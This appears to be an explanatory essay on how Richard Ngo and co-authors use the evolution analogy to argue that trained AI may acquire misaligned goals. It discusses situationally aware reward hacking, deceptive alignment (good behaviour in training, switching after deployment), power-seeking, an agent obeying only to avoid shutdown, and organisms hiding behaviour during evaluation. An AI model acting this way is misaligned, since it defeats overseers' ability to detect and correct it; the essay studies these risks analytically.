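# The evolution analogy in "AGI safety from first principles" and "The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective", 2020 to 2024

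## The two works and the comparison they draw with evolution

People who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) often compare training an AI system with human evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever helped our ancestors' genes to spread, yet few people make spreading their genes an aim in life. They want food, sex, company and the approval of others, all of which used to go along with leaving descendants. AI developers also shape their systems by a process that favours a high score on some measure, so those systems may also end up wanting things that merely went along with the score. Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, drew on this evolution analogy in two works about the dangers of advanced AI.

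In *AGI safety from first principles*, Ngo (2020) tried to make the most compelling case he could that artificial general intelligence (AGI) might threaten humanity's existence. AGI is AI that performs about as well as humans, or better, across a wide range of intellectual tasks. The work's six essays, about 15,000 words in all, center on what Ngo calls the "second species" argument. Humans control the world more than any other species does because their intelligence lets them coordinate complex societies and use advanced technology. AIs that became better than humans at these tasks, and did not want to obey, could leave humanity as only the second most powerful species. A later summary by another writer, *Distilled—AGI Safety from First Principles*, connects this argument to the computer scientist Stuart Russell's "gorilla problem", which is that what happens to gorillas now depends almost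 entirely on humans.

Ngo breaks the argument into four premises:

1. People will build AIs that are much more intelligent than humans.
2. Those AIs will be autonomous agents that pursue large-scale goals.
3. Their goals will be misaligned with ours, meaning that they aim at outcomes humans would not want.
4. The development of such AIs would lead to their gaining control of humanity's future.

Ngo claims only a significant chance that all this will happen if nobody makes a concerted effort to prevent it. In the conclusion to *AGI safety from first principles* he ranks the premises from most to least confident, each conditional on those before it: the first, the fourth, the third, then the second. He is therefore least confident in the two premises about goals, which are also where he most needs an example of a generally intelligent thing that has goals. In the introduction he warns that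 AI development and human evolution "aren't fully analogous", but defends the comparison because humans are the only such example available. He also concedes that his arguments about goals may rely too heavily on anthropomorphism, though he does not see how to reason about generally intelligent systems without any. According to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that interviewed him for its podcast, he spent a year on a PhD at Cambridge about this analogy before leaving for OpenAI in 2021.

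Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2024) rebuilt much of the case for a different audience in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, a position paper for the machine learning conference ICLR. It consists mainly of conceptual analysis of other people's findings. They complain that most earlier writing on the subject stayed with abstract concepts from classical AI, and that the writing on deep learning (the training of large neural networks) was very informal and paid little attention to the technical literature. They give Ngo's own 2020 essays as one of two examples of this informal writing. The essays were also meant to hold for AI built by quite different methods, whereas the paper commits to one concrete account of how developers might train an AGI.

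### How the paper supposes developers will train an AGI

A neural network uses a very large set of adjustable numbers, its weights, to turn inputs into outputs. Gradient descent is the standard way to set them. If *w* stands for the weights and *L*(*w*) for the network's error on its training examples, each step replaces *w* with *w* − η∇*L*(*w*), where ∇*L*(*w*) is the direction in which the error rises fastest and η is a small step size. Each step moves the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and after many steps the error is low. In the AXRP interview *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, Ngo described this as giving a system a feedback signal and adjusting the whole system in response, so that gradient descent shapes all its parts to work together.

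A policy is a trained network viewed as a rule for choosing actions. In reinforcement learning, a policy acts, receives a reward (a number that scores how well it did), and changes so that highly rewarded actions become more likely. For most real tasks, nobody can write down a formula for the reward. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) instead trains a reward function to match people's judgments of the policy's outputs.

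Ngo and colleagues assume that developers first pretrain one large network to predict data such as text, then fine-tune it with RLHF on a wide range of computer-based tasks. OpenAI made ChatGPT in roughly this way, but they assume the result is far more capable than the models of that time. They also make the simplifying assumption that training ends before deployment begins. They defend this partly on the ground that further training would not remove the problem they care about, because the world keeps changing and a policy would still encounter situations unlike those in which it learned.

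### The mapping and the inference

With these terms in place, the analogy can take the form of a table.

| In human evolution | In AI training |
|---|---|
| Natural selection | The training process, chiefly gradient descent |
| Genetic fitness (how well an organism's genes spread to later generations) | The training objective, such as low error or high reward |
| The ancestral environment, where human ancestors evolved | The training data and tasks |
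| Humans | The trained system |
| Modern life | Deployment |

*Distilled* makes the lower rows explicit by referring to our "evolutionary training" in sub-Saharan Africa and our "deployment" in modern life. The conference paper covers the upper rows in a single parenthesis, where Ngo and colleagues say that humans evolved goals, such as social approval, that were correlated with genetic fitness in the ancestral environment.

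Spelled out, the basic inference runs as follows:

1. Natural selection shaped humans by favouring whatever raised genetic fitness in the ancestral environment.
2. The humans who resulted do not, for the most part, want genetic fitness. They want things that went along with it there.
3. In modern life those things and genetic fitness can come apart, and humans then pursue what they want, often very competently. Contraception is the stock example.
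4. Training resembles natural selection in the respect that matters here. It changes a system according to how well the system scores, and it does not write the objective into the system as a goal.
5. So a trained system may want things that went along with its training objective, and may competently pursue them in deployment even where they conflict with that objective.

Nearly all the dispute is about the fourth step. Ngo and his co-authors give a reason for it that does not depend on evolution. They argue that a model's goals come from a simple optimization algorithm, which selects for low error and has built-in biases, for instance towards simple goals. The resulting goals need not be the ones people would like. If this argument is right, it holds without evolution, which serves only as an illustration. Otherwise, one species is little evidence for predictions about neural networks, and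 the human case alone could show at most that this kind of mismatch can happen.

The mapping is also looser than a table makes it look. One critical post, *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, objects that fitness is not a fixed target in the way a training objective is. Human wants also come from upbringing as well as from genes. Ngo and colleagues allow for this when they write that humans "evolved (and grow up)" seeking the approval of their peers. In an endnote, they instead compare training to a human lifetime of a few decades, leaving out natural selection. The choice of comparison matters because a child learns to want approval through a process with no obvious resemblance to selection among genomes.

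### From flawed rewards to the pursuit of power

"The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective" lays out its overall argument in a diagram, with arrows from contributing causes to their effects. Evolution does not appear in any of the boxes. The diagram's caption in the preprint, which Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) kept revising for some years, is the fullest short statement of how the parts of the argument connect.

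"The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective" starts with the combination of reward misspecification and situational awareness. Rewards are misspecified when they fail to match what the designer actually prefers. In one case the paper cites, OpenAI researchers used human judgments to train a policy to grab a ball with a claw, and the policy learned to hold the claw between the ball and the camera, where it looked like a successful grasp. Getting high reward through such flaws is called reward hacking. Situational awareness is a model's ability to identify and use knowledge about itself, its training and its circumstances. Ngo and colleagues tested a 2023 version of GPT-4 on hard questions about these topics, and it answered 85% of them correctly.

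A policy with the opportunity and the knowledge could behave as intended most of the time and exploit flaws in the reward only where it predicts that its supervisors will not notice. "The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective" calls this situationally aware reward hacking. It is hard to train away because penalising the misbehaviour that supervisors catch also reinforces the misbehaviour they miss.

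After discussing behaviour, "The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective" turns to a policy's internally represented goals, which are outcomes that the policy represents, predicts how to reach and consistently acts to bring about. The paper's working rule is that, other things being equal, a policy is more likely to learn a goal the more consistently that goal correlates with reward. An unwanted goal could meet this condition in several ways. Supervisors may hold false beliefs and reward answers that fit them, which would teach a policy to be convincing rather than truthful. A policy may learn goals that concern the feedback mechanism itself, such as the number that a supervisor records, and a habit of reward hacking would make this more likely. Or some feature of the training tasks may be spuriously correlated with reward. Many real tasks require a policy to acquire resources,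 for example, so training could keep reinforcing resource acquisition until it became a goal in its own right. The parenthesis about genetic fitness and social approval appears at this point in the argument.

According to the paper, any one of these routes would be enough, so the diagram should be read as a set of alternatives rather than a chain of steps that must all hold. A sceptic who thinks developers will eliminate reward hacking still has to address spurious correlations.

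A misaligned goal is more worrying if it is also broadly scoped, meaning it applies over long periods, at large scales and in unfamiliar situations. Ngo and colleagues expect capable policies to have broadly scoped goals because they will have learned general concepts, and goals framed in general concepts carry over to new settings. They give the example of InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that learned to follow instructions in English and then also followed them in French.

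The paper next discusses how broadly scoped misaligned goals could lead to power-seeking. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis holds that some subgoals, such as acquiring money and tools or keeping one's present goals from being changed, help with almost any final goal. A policy with large and lasting aims would therefore have reason to seek power, and if it also understood its own training, it would have reason to hide this for a while.

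Suppose training always rewards action *a*\*, while the policy's own internal standard favours a different action, *a*ᴿ. If the policy considers only the present step, it takes *a*ᴿ, scores badly, and gradient descent changes it until it takes *a*\*. If it plans ahead, it takes *a*\* throughout training, so gradient descent does little to change its goals and humans have more reason to trust and deploy it. After deployment it switches to *a*ᴿ. The authors call good behaviour adopted for these reasons deceptive alignment. It would make the misaligned goals very hard to find by watching the policy during training.

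The scheme works only if the policy can tell that training is over. As early evidence, "The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective" reports that GPT-4 classified news articles with perfect accuracy when asked whether each text could have been part of its pretraining data. The paper acknowledges that this tested only whether the model could spot inputs that did not fit its pretraining. Knowing whether it is still in training would require more than that.

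### Two things that "evolution" refers to

When Ngo and his co-authors mention evolution, they are usually drawing an analogy to human evolution. Humans evolved rather than being trained by gradient descent, so the analogy is only as strong as the resemblance between the two processes.

In a few places they instead mean digital evolution, in which computer programs copy themselves with random changes and the more successful copies multiply. This is selection in the full sense of the word. *The selfish machine*, a forum post by a writer on biological and cultural evolution, points out that natural selection is not confined to carbon-based life. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called it an algorithm that works wherever a few minimal conditions hold. The conference paper cites digital organisms that evolved to recognise when they were being evaluated and to stop their unwanted behaviour until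 the evaluation ended. In an endnote it also cites an evolutionary algorithm that was supposed to design an oscillator and produced one that used radio signals from nearby computers.

Humans and the digital organisms have nearly opposite weaknesses as evidence about AI. Humans have goals and make plans, but nobody designed the process that produced them or chose its objective. The digital organisms came from an optimization process that people set up for a purpose, but nothing in the paper suggests that the organisms planned anything or understood their situation. Ngo and colleagues describe the organisms' behaviour only as a precursor of what they fear from AI. That behaviour also came from mutation and selection, whereas a neural network's behaviour comes from gradient descent.

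Across the two works, Ngo and his co-authors use evolution in support of these claims:

- A system can be good at what a process selected it for without wanting that thing.
- Selection for an objective can leave a system wanting something that merely correlated with the objective.
- Goals that formed in a small and limited setting can come to cover the whole world, or the distant future.
- The way humans came by their intelligence, their agency and their drive for power tells us something about whether AIs will acquire the same, and human intelligence is probably not the upper limit.
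- A system under selection can come to behave well only while someone is testing it. Here the evidence is digital evolution, and the analogy with humans is not needed.

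## What a system was selected for and what it wants

Ngo's 2020 essays distinguish a system's design objective, which is what evolution or a designer shaped it to do well, from its own goals, which are the outcomes it wants to achieve. A system can have a design objective without having goals of its own. Ngo gives the example of insects, which evolved instincts that let them contribute to complex hierarchical societies without needing to understand what a society is. Dennett called this "competence without comprehension". Ngo thinks the phrase also fits image classifiers and, probably, AlphaStar and OpenAI Five, two AI systems that learned to play the video games StarCraft II and Dota 2.

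The distinction matters because a system with goals would be dangerous in a different way from a system without them. Ngo imagines an AI that plays the stock market very well without understanding how this affects society. It might gain a great deal of power, but it would not be aiming at power, and it would have no reason to hide anything or to look for another route to power if someone blocked the first. Both of Ngo's works are mainly about systems that would do such things, so he has to explain what it takes for a system to have a goal of its own.

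### Three accounts of agency that Ngo rejected

The standard theory of rational choice comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. A utility function *U* gives each outcome *o* a number, and a rational agent takes the action *a* with the highest expected utility, Σ *P*(*o* | *a*) *U*(*o*). Ngo objects that practically any behaviour maximises some utility function. For example, a rock that lies still all day perfectly maximises a function that gives 1 to every history in which the rock lies still and 0 to every other history. The theory therefore gives little idea of what a powerful AI will do.

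Dennett's intentional stance is more modest. It lets us treat a thing as having beliefs and goals whenever that helps us predict it, as when a chess player assumes that the computer wants to protect its queen. Ngo objects that this works only if we already know roughly which goals the thing is likely to have. We know this for people and familiar machines, but not for a neural network with a trillion weights. A commenter on the essay replied that goals tend to be simple, so there are few candidates to try. That helps only if we already have reason to think that the network has a simple goal. Ngo does keep Dennett's idea that calling something an agent is a modelling choice that makes sense only at certain levels of abstraction.

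Both accounts can also assign the wrong goal to a system that tries and fails. If a beginner tries to win at chess but loses, someone who looked only at the moves, and assumed they were the best available for the beginner's purpose, would conclude that the beginner wanted to lose. Ngo therefore wants a definition that refers to what goes on inside the system.

*Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger and colleagues, defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or the like for those that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". Ngo considers this a promising start but sees two faults. The definition does not distinguish human planners from gradient descent, which only searches for small improvements on its current solution. He also doubts that "explicitly represented"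 has a clear meaning, since it is hard to name anything that a human brain represents explicitly.

### The six traits

In place of these accounts, Ngo lists six abilities that make a system more goal-directed:

1. **Self-awareness.** The system understands that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world. A very good model of physics or language might leave itself out of its picture of the world.
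2. **Planning.** It considers a wide range of possible sequences of behaviour, including long ones.
3. **Consequentialism.** It chooses between plans by the value of their outcomes. Humans do this only in part, because we also follow rules about how to act.
4. **Scale.** Its choices respond to effects that are far away or far in the future.
5. **Coherence.** All its parts work towards the one plan it judges best. People who are in two minds lack some of this.
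6. **Flexibility.** It adapts its plans when circumstances change. The opposite is "sphexish" behaviour, a word that comes from a digger wasp said to restart its nest-checking routine every time someone moves its prey.

Each trait is a matter of degree, and Ngo presents the list as a starting point. A calculator probably has none of the six. A GPS navigator is consequentialist to a limited extent, since it reroutes drivers around congestion. Most animals have some self-awareness, consequentialism and coherence. Even a system with all six traits need not be dangerous, because its goals matter too. Ngo says a highly agentic AI whose goal was to remain subordinate to humans might never seek influence.

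### From heuristics to internally represented goals

The later work does not list the six traits. The first version of "The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective", a forum report that Ngo published under his name alone in August 2022, contrasts two ways a policy might choose an action. A policy that follows heuristics goes straight from representing its situation to representing an action. A policy that pursues goals represents the outcomes its actions might lead to and chooses by evaluating them. Its goals are the outcomes it robustly represents as having high value.

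A policy that follows heuristics computes *a* = *f*(*s*), where *s* is the situation. A policy that pursues goals picks the action *a* with the highest *V*(*o*(*s*, *a*)), where *o*(*s*, *a*) is the outcome it predicts and *V* is the value it gives to that outcome. The two can behave the same way for a long time. Suppose one rat has learned to turn left at the end of a corridor, and another has learned where the food is and how to get there. Both turn left until someone moves the food and lets them see where it went. After that, the first rat still turns left and the second goes to the food.

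Ngo thought most policies of the time chose their actions mainly by heuristics. He expected this to change as developers trained policies to act coherently over longer periods, because he found it hard to imagine a policy carrying out a sophisticated strategy in a complex real-world domain without some sense of what it was aiming for. His own earlier example of leafcutter ants counts against this intuition. They farm fungus in colonies of millions, which is sophisticated by most standards, and presumably no ant knows what the farm is for. But natural selection took millions of years to produce that strategy, and a company that wants an AI to handle unfamiliar problems cannot wait for instincts to form.

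With Chan and Mindermann as co-authors, the definition became a set of three conditions, which Ngo and colleagues had in place by December 2022. The September 2023 text put a single sentence in their place, under which a policy has internally represented goals if it regularly decides what to do by predicting which behaviour will bring about the outcomes it favours. Ngo and colleagues illustrated this with PlaNet, an agent that Danijar Hafner and others described in 2018. PlaNet learns three models:

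- a state model, *q*(*s*ₜ | *o*≤ₜ, *a*<ₜ), which estimates the present state of the world from past observations and actions;
- a transition model, *p*(*s*ₜ | *s*ₜ₋₁, *a*ₜ₋₁), which predicts the next state from the last state and action;
- a reward model, *p*(*r*ₜ | *s*ₜ), which predicts how much reward a state will bring.

At each step, PlaNet generates many possible sequences of actions for the next *H* steps. It uses the transition model to predict where each sequence would lead and the reward model to estimate its total reward. It then generates new sequences similar to the better ones and repeats the process. If the reward model has learned robust representations of desirable outcomes, those outcomes are PlaNet's goals.

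The example is useful because it shows which part of the system would hold the goal. It also separates what an agent aims at from how well it pursues that aim. A better transition model makes such an agent more competent, but if its reward model is biased, it gets better at pursuing the wrong thing. Ngo and colleagues admit, however, that nobody knows exactly which representations PlaNet learned.

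A single large network has no part with the label "reward model", so the conference paper returned to conditions that such a network could also meet. Ngo and colleagues there require three things of a policy:

1. It represents high-level features of the world that it could affect by what it does. The paper calls these outcomes.
2. It represents forecasts of what would follow from each of its high-level actions, or plans.
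3. It consistently relies on both when it acts, and picks whatever it expects to bring about certain outcomes rather than others. The outcomes it favours are its goals.

These three conditions are less demanding than the 2020 list. The second and third include planning and consequentialism. Self-awareness and scale now appear elsewhere in the argument, as situational awareness and broadly scoped goals. Little remains of coherence and flexibility except the word "consistently". A policy could therefore meet all three conditions while being short-sighted and unaware of itself.

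Ngo and colleagues considered a stricter definition, closer to Hubinger's, under which a policy would have to make decisions using an internal value, reward or utility function. They did not adopt it because it is hard to specify what would qualify. They also note that one can read "consistently" strictly, so that a policy must pursue a goal even when doing so serves no other purpose, and only things it pursues for their own sake count as goals.

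### An insect, a person, a chess program and a chatbot

An ant probably doesn't meet the conditions for having its design objective, the growth of its colony, as a goal. Nothing suggests that it represents that growth as an outcome or predicts which of its actions would bring it about. It may still represent smaller things, such as the way back to the nest, so it could have minor goals of its own.

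A person who wants a colleague's approval meets all three conditions. She can picture the colleague being pleased with her, she expects that praise will help and criticism will not, and she chooses to praise. Genetic fitness plays no part in her reasoning, although it helps to explain why she cares. A reader of the 2020 essays pointed out to Ngo, however, that people also act from habit, by imitation, or because something feels good. For example, someone who smiles at everyone he meets may not be predicting anything.

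AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and other board games, is the clearest case. Programmers wrote a search algorithm that works through possible sequences of moves, and the program gives a value to the positions they lead to. Single moves and board positions are arguably not the "high-level" actions and outcomes that the definition calls for, but AlphaZero otherwise fits well. Its goal is to win, as its designers intended. An internally represented goal is therefore a problem only when training instils a different goal from the intended one.

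It is harder to tell whether chatbots have goals. Ngo and colleagues suggest that GPT-3, an OpenAI language model trained only to predict text, may have represented an outcome such as "a coherent paragraph describing the rules of baseball" and chosen each output to achieve it. It may equally have produced the paragraph word by word, using patterns learned from an enormous amount of text. The paragraph would look the same in either case. A chatbot's apparent goals also change with each request, and it is not obvious that a goal lasting one conversation meets a condition that includes the word "consistently".

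### What human evolution can establish

Humans show that an optimization process that selects for one thing can produce a creature with goals of its own, and not only competent habits. Natural selection has no foresight and did not specify anyone's goals, yet people make plans, pursue them for decades and change them when they fail.

But evolution also produced less goal-directed systems, such as ants, and it produced both kinds of system within the human body. Ngo remarks that the human visual system does very useful cognition without being very goal-directed, and he compares it to language models that might come to answer questions no human can answer while still lacking the six traits. These examples therefore don't show whether a network trained by gradient descent will be goal-directed. In 2020 Ngo thought that agency would not arise without selection for it, which makes the answer depend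 on how developers train their systems. The direct way to find out is to examine trained networks.

### Planning inside trained networks

When Ngo and colleagues wrote their paper, most of the detailed evidence came from games and simulated navigation. Thomas McGrath and others found in 2021 that AlphaZero learned many human chess concepts, including some, such as king safety, that also appear in the hand-written evaluation function of the chess program Stockfish. Max Jaderberg and others trained a policy to play Capture the Flag in a first-person shooter and found individual neurons that responded to events such as the loss of the agent's flag. These results bear on the first condition because the networks represented things that might serve as outcomes. On the second condition, Daniel Freeman and others found that agents in a simple car-racing game learned to predict the results of their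 actions as a by-product of ordinary reinforcement learning.

In 2019, Arthur Guez and others presented the evidence that comes closest to meeting the whole definition. It suggests that networks trained only to produce actions can learn to plan without a built-in planning algorithm, and that this planning carries over to problems harder than those in training. Ngo and colleagues conclude from all this that the necessary elements can occur, but leave open how far existing policies combine them. They add that their argument does not depend on a firm answer about existing networks, only on the prediction that such goals will become much more common over time.

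Researchers have since looked for planning in language models with stricter tests. Much of the earlier work used probes, which are small classifiers that read information off a network's internal activity. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, argue that successful probing is not enough to show planning. A network may contain information that it never uses, and a model that always prints 0, 2, 4, 6 has predictable future outputs without having planned them. They therefore require that an internal representation of a later word cause the model both to produce that word (forward planning) and to write a lead-up that suits it (backward planning).

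Hanna and Ameisen's simplest task uses English articles. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", a model should write "an" because the next word will be "accountant". They tested Qwen-3, a family of open models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. All the models wrote "a" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it. Only the model with 14 billion weights did as well with "an", and the two smallest always wrote "a". In a similar counting task, smaller models could work out that one dog was left and still write "there are 1 dog".

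To see what caused these answers, Hanna and Ameisen broke down the models' internal activity into features, each of which ideally responds to a single concept. They found features for words such as "accountant" that were active before the article appeared. Switching these features off made the models get "an" wrong more often. In cases that a model had failed, multiplying the features' activity by five drastically improved performance on "an", while boosting random features did not help. Neither intervention had much effect on "a", which the models tend to write anyway. The effects were much weaker when the rest of the network could not respond to the change, so the "accountant" feature seems to work largely through other features that help choose the article.

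This is planning by the two-part definition, but only one word ahead. To test for planning over a longer range, Hanna and Ameisen had the models complete 985 rhyming couplets. Jack Lindsey and others at Anthropic had already found in 2025 that Claude 3.5 Haiku, given a first line ending in "grab it", represented "rabbit" before it wrote the second line. When they altered that representation, both the rhyme and the words leading up to it changed.

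The Qwen-3 models showed less planning. The largest rhymed about 60% of the time, and when Hanna and Ameisen replaced the features for one rhyme with those for another, the larger models switched to the new rhyme in about 40% of cases. The words before the rhyme also changed, but a model steered towards the new rhyme was about as likely to reach it from the original words as from the altered ones. So the models planned forward, but there was no strong sign that they planned backward.

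Other researchers have reached similarly mixed results. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) proposes much the same two-part test: a feature must encode a future word and influence the words before it. In *Where's the Plan?* (2026), every Qwen3 model up to 32 billion weights and every Llama-3 model up to 70 billion held information at a line break that could have served as a plan, but kept relying on the token for the last word. A probe alone would have suggested that these models were planning. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues, 2025) found that how far ahead a model computes depends on the task, and that models retain information about correct continuations they end up not using. Retaining alternatives goes a small way towards meeting the second condition, which requires a policy to represent where different plans would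 lead, but it is much less than comparing their consequences.

Some experiments study something more like a goal than a single word. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) examines models as they carry out multi-step coding tasks, such as writing a sorting program. It identifies components, called goal heads, whose output encodes the next sub-goal. This encoding can trigger the same sub-goal in a different programming language, where the model has to write quite different text to achieve it. The researchers could also turn the encoding into plain English descriptions, which were informative about a misaligned model's intentions even though the heads came from coding tasks.

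*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) studies an agent moving through a two-dimensional grid towards a target. Probes recovered a coarse internal map of the grid, including the approximate positions of the agent and the target, and plans of several steps. The agent's actions broadly matched the map and plans. Because this part of the evidence comes from probes, it does not show that the map caused the actions.

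These results make it hard to argue that language models only follow heuristics, but they give less support to the idea that such models have goals of their own in Ngo's sense. The task supplies goals such as a sorting program or a target square, and the model may drop them when the task ends. Ngo's argument is about goals that training leaves in a system and that persist whatever the user asks for. The misaligned model comes closer to showing such goals, as does a 2025 study of hidden goals by Samuel Marks and others, which *ParaScopes* (2025) cites as evidence that models can represent goal states that guide what they write. Neither result shows how often ordinary training produces such goals.

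The weak planning in Qwen-3 is not very reassuring either. Hanna and Ameisen found that planning increased with size, and they describe Claude as vastly larger and more competent than the small open models that researchers usually study. They also suggest that the training method might matter. In pretraining, a model that predicts the wrong article is still given the right one before it predicts the next word. In reinforcement learning on its own outputs, the model has to continue from the wrong article, which may encourage more planning. If they are right, the fine-tuning stage that worries Ngo and colleagues also puts more pressure on models to plan.

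### Whether "explicitly represented" means anything

Ngo's question about what a human brain represents explicitly also raises a problem for his own account. A reader of the 2020 essays pointed out that a system which ranks plans by their outcomes needs something to rank them with, so the first three traits seem to describe an optimizer. Ngo answered that his definition relied more on a system representing the value of its choices than on an explicit objective function, but that he did not know how much of an improvement this was.

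The objection succeeds if "explicitly" means that the system must contain a readable formula for its goal. As far as anyone knows, people have no such formula in their heads, and an argument that starts from people can't use a definition of goals that excludes them. The later definitions avoid this problem by allowing a network to represent its goals implicitly, in its weights and activity. But critics could then object that these definitions are too broad, because one can find an implicit representation of almost anything in a large enough network.

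The experiments on language models suggest that we can treat an internal state as representing a goal if changing that state redirects the system towards a different outcome, by whatever steps the new outcome requires. The sub-goals that carry over from one programming language to another come close to passing this test, because the same internal state leads to different text in each language. The representation can also be spread across several features. Qwen-3 encodes a rhyme such as "-ayed" in separate features for the vowel and the final consonant, and Hanna and Ameisen changed the rhyme by acting on such features together.

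The test is less helpful for describing a goal once someone has found it. A state that makes a model write "accountant" could be part of a plan to say that word, to say something true, or to please the user. Human goals can be just as ambiguous. A man who works for his manager's praise may want the praise itself, a promotion, or only to keep his job, and he may not know which. To find out what people want, we usually ask them and watch what they do when their options change. Asking is less reliable with a language model. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* notes critics' warning that a system trained to mimic human language may appear to have intentions whether or not it has any.

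## Why selection may instil a correlate of the objective

Ngo relies on human evolution most heavily when he predicts what goals a system will have if training gives it goals of its own.

In "Alignment", the fourth of the 2020 essays, Ngo separates two ways for a system to end up with the wrong goals. Outer misalignment occurs when developers train it on an objective function (the formula that scores its behaviour) that fails to capture what they want. In inner misalignment, the objective function does capture what they want, but the system develops different goals. Ngo thinks inner misalignment is likely when a subgoal, such as gathering resources or information, reliably helps agents score well. Training could then select agents that care about the subgoal for its own sake.

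Ngo's example is human evolution. Love, happiness and social status helped our ancestors to pass on their genes, so humans evolved to care about them. People have since become powerful enough to reshape the world to suit these wants, but they don't use that power in the way that would maximise genetic fitness. Ngo points out that maximising fitness would involve things like frequently donating sperm or eggs, which most people have probably never considered.

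The same essay gives a non-biological example in which developers reward an agent whenever it follows an instruction, hoping that it will come to value obedience. But the agent may obey only because it expects people to shut it down otherwise. Each reward then reinforces its goal of survival. An agent that valued survival would behave like one that valued obedience until it could disobey without being shut down.

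Both examples work because training responds to what a system does, whatever its reasons. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, when a policy takes action *a* in situation *s* and receives reward *R*, the algorithm replaces the weights *w* with *w* + η*R*∇log π(*a* | *s*), where π(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the policy gave to that action. This change makes a well-rewarded action more likely next time by strengthening whatever computation produced it, and no term in the formula represents the policy's reason for acting. Similarly, if a man's wish for status led him to father more surviving children, natural selection spread his genes whether or not he had wanted children.

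This explains how a correlate of the objective could survive training, but not why a network would learn it instead of the objective itself. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) suggest that a correlate may be easier for a network to detect and may turn up more often. They also draw a comparison with evolution, observing that people tend to care more about food or love than about the number of their descendants. A person can learn something from every meal, but a meal's effect on their number of grandchildren takes decades to appear. Langosco and colleagues also cite Satinder Singh and others, who noted in 2010 that an agent with limited experience or computing power often does better on the true objective if its designers train it on a proxy. By that reasoning, a taste for rich food served early humans better than an interest in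 genetic fitness would have, as long as their way of life stayed much the same.

### The route that evolution illustrates

"The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective" gives the wish for social approval as its example, citing a 2013 work by the psychologists Mark Leary and Catherine Cottrell. Presumably, someone whom the group rejected would have struggled to find food, protection or a mate. A strong wish for acceptance would therefore have led to more descendants, even among people who never thought about having them.

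This example illustrates only one of the paper's three routes to misaligned goals, spurious correlation with reward. Wider training would remove many such correlations, but Ngo and colleagues expect some to remain. They add in an endnote that the correlation need not be perfect, since a policy might learn the misaligned goal along with narrow exceptions for the few cases in which it did not lead to reward.

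Selection may also instil a correlate of the objective when the reward is consistently misspecified, for instance by misinformed supervisors. Ngo and colleagues think some of the resulting behaviour may appear only in larger models. Small language models commonly ignore false labels in a prompt's examples, while larger models can detect that the labels are consistently wrong and then produce more falsehoods themselves.

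The remaining route, fixation on the feedback mechanism, could occur even with a perfect reward function, because a model can get a high score under any reward function by tampering with the record of its reward.

Langosco and colleagues give a test that helps classify the human case: whether the behaviour scores highly on the reward that trained the system. When a reward is misspecified, the unintended behaviour scores highly. In goal misgeneralization, the system competently pursues the wrong goal in new conditions and scores poorly. People who use contraception to avoid having children score poorly on genetic fitness, so they resemble a policy that has learned a spurious correlate. A policy that flatters its supervisors or edits the record of its own reward would still score highly, as in misspecification.

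Misspecification also requires a designer whose wishes the reward can fail to match. *The Evolution Argument Sucks*, a critical forum post, objects that evolution is not a person and has no goals. This is a good reason not to treat genetic fitness as an objective that somebody specified badly. It is a weaker objection to the parallel with spurious correlations, which requires only a process that favours one thing and a creature that pursues another.

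The closest human parallels to fixation on feedback develop within a person's lifetime, such as addiction to drugs that act on the brain's reward system. In his August 2022 report, Ngo mentions that most people avoid heroin even though they know that trying it would make them value it more. He uses the example to illustrate how a system might protect its goals from further training, but it also suggests that people do not usually end up wanting the reward signal itself.

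Objections to the evolution analogy therefore do not affect a large part of the argument. Even if humans were no guide to neural networks, developers would still have to worry about supervisors rewarding the wrong things.

### Keys and boxes

Langosco and colleagues provide the paper's main example of a spurious correlation in an artificial system. Following a 2019 suggestion by Matthew Barnett, they built a maze containing keys and chests, which Ngo and colleagues call boxes. The agent picks up any key it comes across. If it reaches a box while holding a key, the box opens and the key disappears. The agent is rewarded for each box it opens but not for collecting keys.

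The wrong goal can go unnoticed in training. To use invented figures, suppose a maze has 3 keys and 10 boxes, and each key opens only one box. An agent that cares about boxes will collect all 3 keys to open as many boxes as it can. An agent that cares about keys will also collect all 3, and if it opens boxes once there are no keys left to find, it will also open 3, so counting opened boxes does not distinguish the two agents.

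In a maze with 10 keys and 3 boxes, the agent that cares about boxes needs only 3 keys, but the agent that cares about keys also spends time collecting the other 7, which it will never use.

The delay is costly because reinforcement learning usually gives less weight to later rewards. Suppose that it takes 5 steps to reach each key or box, and that a reward loses 1% of its value with every step. The two agents then earn the following totals:

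| | Training maze (3 keys, 10 boxes) | New maze (10 keys, 3 boxes) |
|---|---|---|
| Uses each key as soon as it has it | 2.46 | 2.46 |
| Collects every key before opening a box | 2.34 | 1.64 |

In the training maze, an agent that collects all the keys first loses about 5% of the possible reward, so training puts only slight pressure on it to drop the habit. In the new maze, it loses a third of the possible reward by doing the same thing.

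In the real experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained the agent in mazes with twice as many boxes as keys, then tested it in mazes with twice as many keys as boxes. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last box, although half of them were useless. (Ngo and colleagues slightly overstate this by saying that most were.) Occasionally the agent started trying to collect the pictures of its own keys in the corner of the screen, and continued until the episode ended.

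"Spurious" is an odd word for this correlation, because keys do help an agent open boxes, just as approval helped our ancestors have children. The agent's mistake was to keep pursuing keys when it already had enough. The experiment therefore matches the evolutionary story more closely than many other examples of goal misgeneralization, in which the correlate only happens to coincide with the objective in the training levels.

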